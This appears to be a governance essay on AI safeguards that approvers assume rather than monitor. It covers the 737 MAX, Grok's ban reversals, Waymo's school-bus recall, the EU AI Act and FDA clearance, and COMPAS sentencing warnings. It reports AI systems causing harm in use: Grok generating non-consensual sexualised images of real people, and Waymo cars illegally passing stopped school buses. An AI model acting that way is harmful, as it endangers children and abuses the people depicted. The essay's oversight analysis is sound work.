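# Safeguards assumed rather than monitored in AI governance decisions

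## What does it mean to assume that a safeguard works?

Approvals of AI systems usually depend on safeguards. An approval is any decision that lets an AI system go into use or stay in use, whether by a regulator, a court, or the company that built it. A safeguard is any measure meant to lower a risk from the system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a human who reviews the output, a software fix, or isolation from the internet. The people who decide can seldom watch the safeguard work under real conditions, so they approve the system based on a description of the safeguard that they find credible.

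A safeguard is monitored if, after its approval, someone measures how it performs in use and some person or body has a duty to act on the result. It is assumed if nobody measures its performance and everyone relies on what they accepted on the day of approval. The same filter can be monitored or assumed, depending on the arrangements around it. An assumed safeguard may work well for years, but if it doesn't, nothing in the approval will bring the failure to anyone's attention.

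### From a named hazard to a decision

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that knows a lot of chemistry. The company names a hazard, which is that people may ask the chatbot to help make a poison. It describes a safeguard, a filter that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. It claims an effect, for example that the filter stops 99.9% of them. It uses the size of the hazard and the claimed effect to infer the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the filter works as claimed. Then somebody decides whether the residual risk is low enough.

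Nobody has observed the residual risk at this point. It comes out of a calculation, and any error in the claimed effect passes straight into it. The calculation also rests on more than one claim. A premise is a factual claim about a safeguard on which an approval depends, and "the filter keeps the risk low" contains at least five of them:

1. The safeguard exists. Somebody has built it and switched it on in the version that people actually use.
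2. People use it as described. A reviewer who has the power to overrule the system, but passes every output unread, is a safeguard only on paper.
3. It works at the claimed rate.
4. It covers all the relevant cases, including the languages, users and kinds of attack that the testers left out.
5. It keeps working after changes to the model, to the safeguard itself, or to the way people use them.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others. For example, a careful laboratory test can establish the rate without showing whether anyone switched the filter on.

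The residual risk depends on the share of hazardous requests that the filter misses. If N hazardous requests arrive and the filter stops a share e of them, N × (1 − e) get through. Of 1,000,000 hazardous requests, a filter that stops 99.9% lets 1,000 through, and one that stops 95% lets 50,000 through. The second filter leaves fifty times the residual risk, even though the two rates differ by less than five percentage points. Small miss rates are also hard to measure, because telling one in a thousand from one in ten thousand takes a test with thousands of requests.

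Gaps in coverage can do more damage than a modest error in the rate. Suppose the filter does stop 99.9% of requests in English, but a tenth of the million arrive in a language it cannot process. It then misses 900 of the English requests and all 100,000 of the others, about a hundred times the number in the approval papers. Further tests in English will still show 99.9%. A second filter can also help less than expected. Two filters that each stop 95% would together let through 2,500 of the million if their misses were unrelated, but the number would stay at 50,000 if the same tricks of phrasing got past both.

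### The Boeing 737 MAX

All five premises failed in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which investigators have documented in unusual detail. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor wrongly read high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and if the pilots trimmed the aircraft back up, it would push the nose down again five seconds later.

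Boeing had identified this hazard and relied on the crew as the safeguard against it. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, allowed such assumptions. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the FAA accepted the rating. The rating determined the design requirements,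 and a "major" rating did not require Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors.

Boeing's engineers tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. They did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so they left out the failure's other effects: the "stick shaker", which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in flight would have to deal with these at the same time as the stabiliser movement.

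On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The left sensor had read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing all 157 aboard. Its crew seems to have used the cutout switches, the central step of the memorised procedure, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. Shortly before impact the electric trim had power again and MCAS activated once more. The NTSB also examined the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew met the same fault and landed safely. It found that the pilots' responses on the three flights differed from one another and did not match Boeing's assumptions. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, described "a gap"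 between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed and what these crews experienced, with several alarms going off at once.

The board worked from preliminary accident reports and set out to evaluate the assumption, not to judge the pilots. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect a crew's response. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA, the most general of which was to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots before relying on them.

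FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognise and respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which one Boeing pilot took about four seconds and another took more than ten, a delay the second pilot found "catastrophic". Boeing repeated that result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had passed it to the FAA. The committee also quotes *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), in which the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, reported finding no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

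The other premises also failed. A warning that the two sensors disagreed was standard equipment on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which fewer than a fifth of those delivered had. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 but postponed the fix until 2020 and kept delivering aircraft, maintaining that the missing alert did not reduce safety. Most of the pilots who were supposed to counter MCAS did not know it existed, because Boeing had not told them. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. It repeated its simulator assessment and kept the "major" rating, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the change.

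The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, which openly argues a case against Boeing and the FAA. Other causes also contributed, including a badly calibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft that a repair firm and a mechanic both failed to catch. Still, the most telling episode comes from the FAA's own analysis in December 2018, after the first crash. FAA staff assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to MCAS, and forecast that without a software fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019. In the meantime, it relied on an emergency directive that reminded pilots of the procedure.

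The same arithmetic applies to the forecast, with pilots in place of the filter. The FAA forecast 15 crashes on the assumption that one in 100 pilots would fail. If crashes scale with the share of pilots who fail, a rate of one in ten would mean over 150. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15 crashes come to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet flew at most about 100 aircraft-years between the analysis and the Ethiopian crash, so on the FAA's assumption, the chance of a second crash that soon was roughly one in 100. It may have been terrible luck, but more probably the assumed failure rate was wrong, and the FAA had no measurements from real flights to correct it.

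### Why decision makers assume

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found plenty of commercial pressure at Boeing, which was racing a rival Airbus model. But even careful approvers under no such pressure make assumptions, because there is little evidence before use. Developers test AI systems mostly in controlled settings, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests cannot account for what happens in real use. An approver who required evidence from real use first would never approve anything.

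The developer holds the evidence that does exist. According to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), AI companies and the firms that build on their models hold the records of who uses a system and for what, and regulators mostly lack the power to demand them. Some of the reluctance to share these records is reasonable, since they include private conversations. Whatever the reason, the party that wants the approval both supplies the claim about the safeguard and holds the data that could refute it.

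Delay also does harm, and not only to the applicant. If a diagnostic program could catch tumours that doctors miss, doctors will keep missing them during a year spent collecting more data. The patients with those tumours are as real as the ones a faulty program would harm, but they are harder to identify.

Many legal tests also cover only whether the applicant has met the requirements on the day of the decision. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice of March 2026, states that applicants "are entitled to" a certificate once they have shown compliance, the FAA has agreed, and it has found no unsafe feature in the design. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA both reviewed the certification of MCAS and concluded that nobody had broken a rule. They may well have been right, which is worrying because an approval can satisfy every requirement and still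 rest on a false premise if the requirements allow it.

Congress has since changed aviation law to require manufacturers to disclose new information that would materially alter what they told the regulator. In a notice, the FAA interprets this to include anything that could undermine a "certification assumption". More than five years after the law passed, the notice was still non-binding interim guidance, and the FAA was still writing the rule. The FAA was also slow to revise its guidance on reaction times. *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* (Broderick) reported a target of the end of 2025. A duty to disclose is also weaker than a duty to measure, because a company that doesn't collect the information has nothing to disclose.

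### When assuming is reasonable

Every approval assumes something, and even monitoring assumes that the monitor works. An agency that tried to measure every safeguard would have little staff left for the important ones. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended keeping the MAX in the air on similar grounds, telling committee staff that "we rely on the pilots to do certain things". Passengers rely on pilots too, and in 2009 Chesley Sullenberger justified that reliance by landing a crippled airliner on the Hudson River with all 155 people alive. But he also told Congress that designers should not set traps for pilots and count on them to escape.

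A rough calculation shows when a safeguard is worth monitoring. Let p be the chance that the safeguard doesn't work, h the harm done in each month that nobody notices, and T the number of months by which monitoring would bring the discovery forward. Monitoring is worthwhile when p × h × T exceeds its cost. Take a program that sorts a company's incoming mail, with a rule that sends doubtful letters to a clerk. If the rule fails, someone finds a misfiled letter within days, complains, and moves it to the right place, which undoes the damage. T is therefore close to zero and h is small. Even if p is high, it makes sense to assume that the rule works and fix it when it breaks, because a monthly audit would waste money.

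The chatbot's filter is at the opposite end. A person who gets the recipe for a poison has no reason to report it, so without monitoring the failure may stay hidden until someone dies, when correcting it is too late to help that person. The estimates of p and h also often come from whoever made the claim. A failure has to be visible to somebody who can act on it. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated when it shouldn't have on the same aircraft, and the crew regained control only after a third pilot, riding in the cockpit, told them to use the cutout switches. They landed safely, which made the flight a near miss, an event in which a safeguard failed but no serious harm followed. The captain reported the warning lights but not the use of the switches, and the next crew took off without knowing about it.

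Where a safeguard's failure would be hidden, damaging or permanent, those who approve an activity need a way to detect it. Routine data collection is a duty to record or report performance at set times, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident report is triggered by a particular harmful or dangerous event. A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A stop condition is an event or measurement, named in advance, that suspends or ends an approval. Outside checks are done by people who do not work for the developer, from auditors who visit once to embedded assessors, who are evaluators with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company.

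## What do regulators take on trust when they clear an AI system?

The FAA could at least read Boeing's safety assessment before the 737 MAX carried passengers. Many AI systems reach the public before any regulator has looked at them, so the first official decision comes after something has gone wrong, when the authority must decide whether to accept the developer's promise to fix it. Authorities in Asia made such a decision about a chatbot in early 2026, and the US road safety regulator made one about driverless taxis. In both cases outsiders, mainly reporters and a school district, produced much of the public evidence on how well the fix worked. The EU's AI Act and the US clearance process for medical devices require more evidence, and require it earlier, but they also rely on developers to produce it.

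### Grok in Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts public replies on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by undressing them or putting them in bikinis. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. At least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, or about 8,000 an hour, which is in line with the "thousands" an hour that Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) gives for the peak. Anyone on X could see the images, so the weakness of xAI's safeguards was apparent without a monitoring system.

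Around 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed on 11 January, and the Philippines blocked it too. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts. It also announced further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", without naming the places. By 1 February all three countries had lifted their blocks or were doing so.

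The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) gives the grounds for two decisions to clear Grok. In one, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission cited "confirmation of the implementation of additional preventive and security measures by the platform". It did not name the measures or make clear whether its staff had checked them or X had told it they were in place. Either way, the confirmation covers only the existence of the safeguards and gives no figure for how often they worked.

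Indonesia's Communication and Digital Ministry restored access to Grok on the basis of a written commitment from X that contained "concrete steps". Alexander Sabar, a senior ministry official, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" and said the ministry would keep verifying X's "layered" measures. This is closer to a monitored safeguard, because the ministry has said it will check and has the power to block Grok again. But the reported statement includes no failure rate at which the block would return. Philippine officials also lifted their block. The Malaysian and Philippine agencies did not reply when Reuters later asked them for comment.

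Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the new curbs on Grok. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how they gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using made-up stories in which the person pictured had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time, so other companies had already built safeguards that could block these requests.

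Reuters could not tell whether the second figure was lower because of a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If nothing had changed and the two sets of prompts were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The tests are therefore weak evidence that Grok improved in those two weeks, but strong evidence that it was still failing often at the end of them. xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

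Fewer of the images appeared in public posts, so X had evidently introduced some restrictions. The assumption about coverage failed, because the curbs on public posts did not stop people from getting the same kind of image by prompting the chatbot. The tests do not prove any of the three authorities wrong, though. The reporters worked from two countries, and Grok may have refused the same prompts in Malaysia if Malaysia was among the places with tighter limits. They also did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so some of the images may have been legal. Still, the tests took nine people, 98 prompts and five days, and any of the three authorities could have repeated them from inside its own country before lifting the block.

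Regulators still had reasons to lift the blocks. Public images had caused the outcry, and there were now far fewer of them. The blocks also cut off everyone who used Grok for something harmless. An authority that can quickly restore a block can risk lifting it, provided it would find out if the abuse continued. It would find out about public posts, but when someone makes images in a private chat and passes them around an office, the victim may never see them, let alone report them.

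Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, called X's curbs "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The European Commission said it would carefully assess the curbs and announced its own investigation on 26 January. California's attorney general had sent X and xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. None of the three had published a conclusion when Reuters reported its results.

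### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates if defects appear. Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and did not require state authorisation until May 2026. The approvals in this case were therefore decisions to let the cars keep running after a fault was found, and Waymo made most of them itself.

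The fault concerned school buses, for which Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, while the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. Waymo explained the cause in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in its way, and the car drove on. On this account, the cars had waited correctly until the update, and the assumption that failed was that they would continue to do so when another part of the software changed.

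Waymo's own monitoring detected an example on 22 September. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off, and a video of it reached the media. Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

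The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), in Texas, to check its own bus footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, an assistant chief of the district's police says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But in 2024 the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch motorists who passed them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the recordings repeatedly showed Waymo's cars doing so.

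On 5 November Waymo assured the district in a letter that it had updated its software to deal with the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after the assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk and declined.

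The recall report suggests a simpler explanation for those five violations: some or all of the cars may not have had the new software yet. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November, the date of its letter, and reached the last cars on 17 November. The most recent violation in the district's count took place on 14 November. If the letter referred to this update, the district had received an assurance about a safeguard that most of the cars on its streets still lacked, and the premise that failed was that the safeguard existed.

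The regulator was no better informed. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs the NHTSA office that investigates defects, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at the hours the district named, whether it had developed or installed a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The installation had been complete for a week by then.

Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools. The filing of 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update, so the recall itself changed none of them. In the filing, Waymo calls its validation of the update "successful" but gives no test results or violation rates from before or after it. Waymo links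 12 citations to the fault, all from before the installation was complete. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then, so several either had another cause or were missing from Waymo's list. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded six more and that police there also cited Waymo.

Violations continued after 17 November. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January and 25 by March. Waymo paid every ticket on time, which persuaded the district's police that the company knew about each one.

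The update covered one cause of illegal passing, the software fault in the recall, but one of these later violations resulted from a wrong answer by a second safeguard, a human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it met an oncoming school bus with its lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car stopped before any other vehicle did, then sent a question to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who advises cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

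The update may still have reduced violations. Austin recorded about 1.5 a week before the update and six in the about 16 weeks after it, or about 0.4 a week. Even allowing for the winter holidays, the rate fell by roughly 70%, although Waymo's fleet and routes may have changed in that time.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency uses recall queries to examine whether completed recalls worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, and it will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate. Most incidents could have happened after the update even if it greatly reduced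 the violation rate, because that period was much longer. For example, if the fault ran for two months before the repair, and the fleet then drove through eight school months with violations at 30% of the old rate, more than half of all violations would still fall after the repair.

NHTSA keeps its total count confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had "no citations since March". That may well be true, but it is a narrower claim than "no violations", because a citation also requires a camera, someone to review the footage and a police force that writes the ticket. Schools were also closed for part of the period.

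Waymo's defence also rests on a comparison with human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and the district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports Waymo's statement that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. By March no Waymo car had struck a child in any of the Austin bus incidents. The comparison looks less favourable for passing buses. Over a school year of 36 weeks, 7,000 passes come to about 190 a week, so in the autumn Waymo accounted for a little under 1% of them. Its share of the city's cars was far smaller. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reports that Waymo had registered only 577 vehicles in all of Texas by May 2026. Robotaxis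 drive many more miles than private cars, so a fair comparison would need the miles each kind drives near buses. The district's police also point out that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A ticket to one Waymo car doesn't change how the others drive unless Waymo changes the software they share.

The school district could check whether the safeguard worked, but its only power over Waymo was to issue tickets of about $300 each. NHTSA could demand a better repair, but it learned of violations from the media, the district and Waymo. Only Waymo had both the data and the ability to take the cars off the road.

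Texas has since created an authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles, described in the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. A company can put its vehicles on the road by acknowledging a written statement that they can obey traffic law and bring themselves to a safe state if the driving system fails. The authorisation is free and does not expire. If the department decides that a vehicle endangers the public, it gives the company time to correct the problem. The company's certification that it has done so may be enough to end the matter; without it, the department proceeds to a decision. The department also says it is unlikely to act unless there is a danger of serious injury or death. California took a harder line in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

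### Internal control under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a check before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Usually the developer, which the Act calls the provider, carries it out. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. For these and most of the other uses on the Act's list, the provider follows a procedure known as conformity assessment based on internal control. The Act's sixth annex sets it out in a few lines:

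1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and other matters.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and enters the system in an EU database, without any outsider having to read the documentation first. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

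The provider of a program that ranks job applicants might identify the hazard that it will mark women down, and name as a safeguard a recruiter who can overrule any ranking. The Act requires the provider to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and that judgment depends heavily on how often recruiters will catch a bad ranking. The provider can show that it built in a way to overrule the program, but it can't observe before the sale whether a customer's recruiters will have the time or inclination to use it. The Act also gives the customer duties, including assigning oversight to competent people, but the customer takes no part in the assessment.

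Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have applied recognised technical standards. AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the procedures in those laws, which often involve a notified body too.

In the Act's preamble, the legislators explained that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but these AI systems posed a different kind of risk. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that internal checks could work if authorities enforced the rules strongly afterwards. This argument is reasonable, because an assessor who doesn't know how to test a hiring program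 would add months of delay and then issue a certificate that people might trust more than the provider's word without much more reason to. The Act also lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses later.

The provider has an interest in the outcome, and the Act relies on enforcement after sale to offset this weakness. Authorities can demand the documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. But they need a reason to look, and a rejected applicant cannot see that the program marks down women as a group. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the procedure has no track record yet.

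### Clearance of medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence before a device goes on sale. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

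A manufacturer might seek FDA clearance for a program that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The manufacturer picks the predicate, runs the program on several hundred stored scans that specialists have already labelled, and reports the share of bleeds it caught and the share of scans without bleeding that it correctly left unflagged. The manufacturer also certifies that, to its knowledge, the submission is truthful and omits nothing material. FDA reviewers question the study design, ask for more data and sometimes refuse clearance, but they seldom run the program themselves.

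That process gives real support to the premise about the rate, at least for scans like the ones in the test. It gives much less support to the premise about coverage, for instance at a hospital whose scanner produces images unlike any in the test set. It gives even less to the premise that radiologists on a busy night will open the flagged scans first. Equivalence adds another assumption, because the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on back through several generations. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the US Supreme Court described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

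The arrangement also has a sensible purpose. The FDA reserves its most demanding review, which usually requires clinical trials, for the devices that could do the most harm. If doctors have used one scan-reading program for years without trouble, requiring the maker of a very similar one to start from scratch would be expensive and delay a useful product. Congress has also told the agency to ask only for the "least burdensome" evidence needed to answer its questions. The arrangement works best when people would have noticed problems with the older device. But a hospital can't easily tell a bleed that a program failed to flag from one that a tired radiologist read late, and clearance seldom requires anyone to measure the program's accuracy afterwards.

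Manufacturers want to keep changing their AI software, but they ordinarily need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to agree to changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, a plan should describe the intended changes and set out a protocol for making and testing them, including the results each new version must achieve. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how the manufacturer will control the risks.

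The maker of the brain scan program might plan to retrain it every year on scans from new hospitals. Its protocol could require each new version to catch at least as many bleeds on a set of test scans as the previous version, with at most a small rise in false alarms. The maker could then release a passing version to hospitals without another submission. If a version failed, the maker would hold it back or ask for a new clearance.

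The FDA accepts these plans on the grounds that a fresh review of every improvement would leave patients with an older, worse version for months. The plans also compare well with the ordinary rule, under which manufacturers initially decide for themselves whether a change is significant enough to need a new clearance. A plan makes them commit to a test and a pass mark before they know the result, and it directly addresses the assumption that a safeguard keeps working after changes.

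The FDA approves the test for retrained versions of an AI system without seeing the results it will later produce. Suppose a retrained version is slightly worse than the pass mark but has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers normally keep trying until something works. The FDA's guidance therefore asks manufacturers to explain how they will keep test data separate from training data, but the manufacturer still runs the tests and keeps the records.

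Congress added two protections. The FDA may require a plan to include a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan. A later manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate must also compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, so that changes the FDA has not reviewed cannot become the standard for the next device.

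## What do courts take on trust?

An FDA reviewer who doubts a manufacturer's figures can ask for more data, but a judge mostly works with what the two sides bring to court, answers the legal question they raise, and moves on to the next case. Judges still decide whether people may keep using an AI system, and when they allow it, they often rely on a safeguard without having seen evidence of how well it works.

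### Warnings for sentencing judges

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to rate three kinds of risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores as one of his reasons for ruling out probation, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

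Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, keeps secret how it calculates the scores, so Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check their accuracy. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges could not check it either, and that they did not even know whether the program was comparing a defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that Loomis could at least check the 21 answers about his record and argue that the scores were wrong. Research on the program's accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found the predictions satisfactory. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending, but a later study there found it reliable, though weaker on violent crime. ProPublica,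 a news organisation, had just reported that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants, which Northpointe disputed. The justices wrote that they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine" on the reliability of this research.

They limited the use of the scores instead. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning that covers five points:

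- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores pick out groups with a high risk, not individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
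- COMPAS was meant for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

This approval assumes that judges who read the warning will give the scores the right weight. Bradley cited a law professor's argument that officials who don't know a tool's limits will probably misuse it, but she cited no study of whether telling them the limits helps. Loomis's case didn't test the warning either, because his judge knew of the corrections department's limits on the scores but not of the court's five points. The justices upheld the sentence largely because the judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may have been right, but nobody can check, because he had already seen the scores when he sentenced Loomis.

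Critics doubted the warnings from the start. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, objected that the warnings leave out how strong each criticism of risk scores is, and that judges lack the training to work it out. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argued that the court's call for judicial discretion eased its own worries about risk scores without reducing the harm they do.

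The best experimental evidence on the warnings since then comes from Engel and Grgić-Hlača's *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Participants got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Plainer wording made essentially no difference. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback and incentives for correct answers, participants followed the program's advice less, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

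These participants were not judges, and they decided on bail, not sentences. A judge who sees hundreds of defendants might take the warnings more seriously, or might stop reading them. *Assessing Risk*, an article in Judicature, notes that very little information has been available on how judges use risk scores in practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis using data from Wisconsin's corrections department, found that sentence length may not follow the COMPAS risk level. Judges may be heeding the warnings, but the same result would appear if they had always sentenced mainly by the seriousness of the crime.

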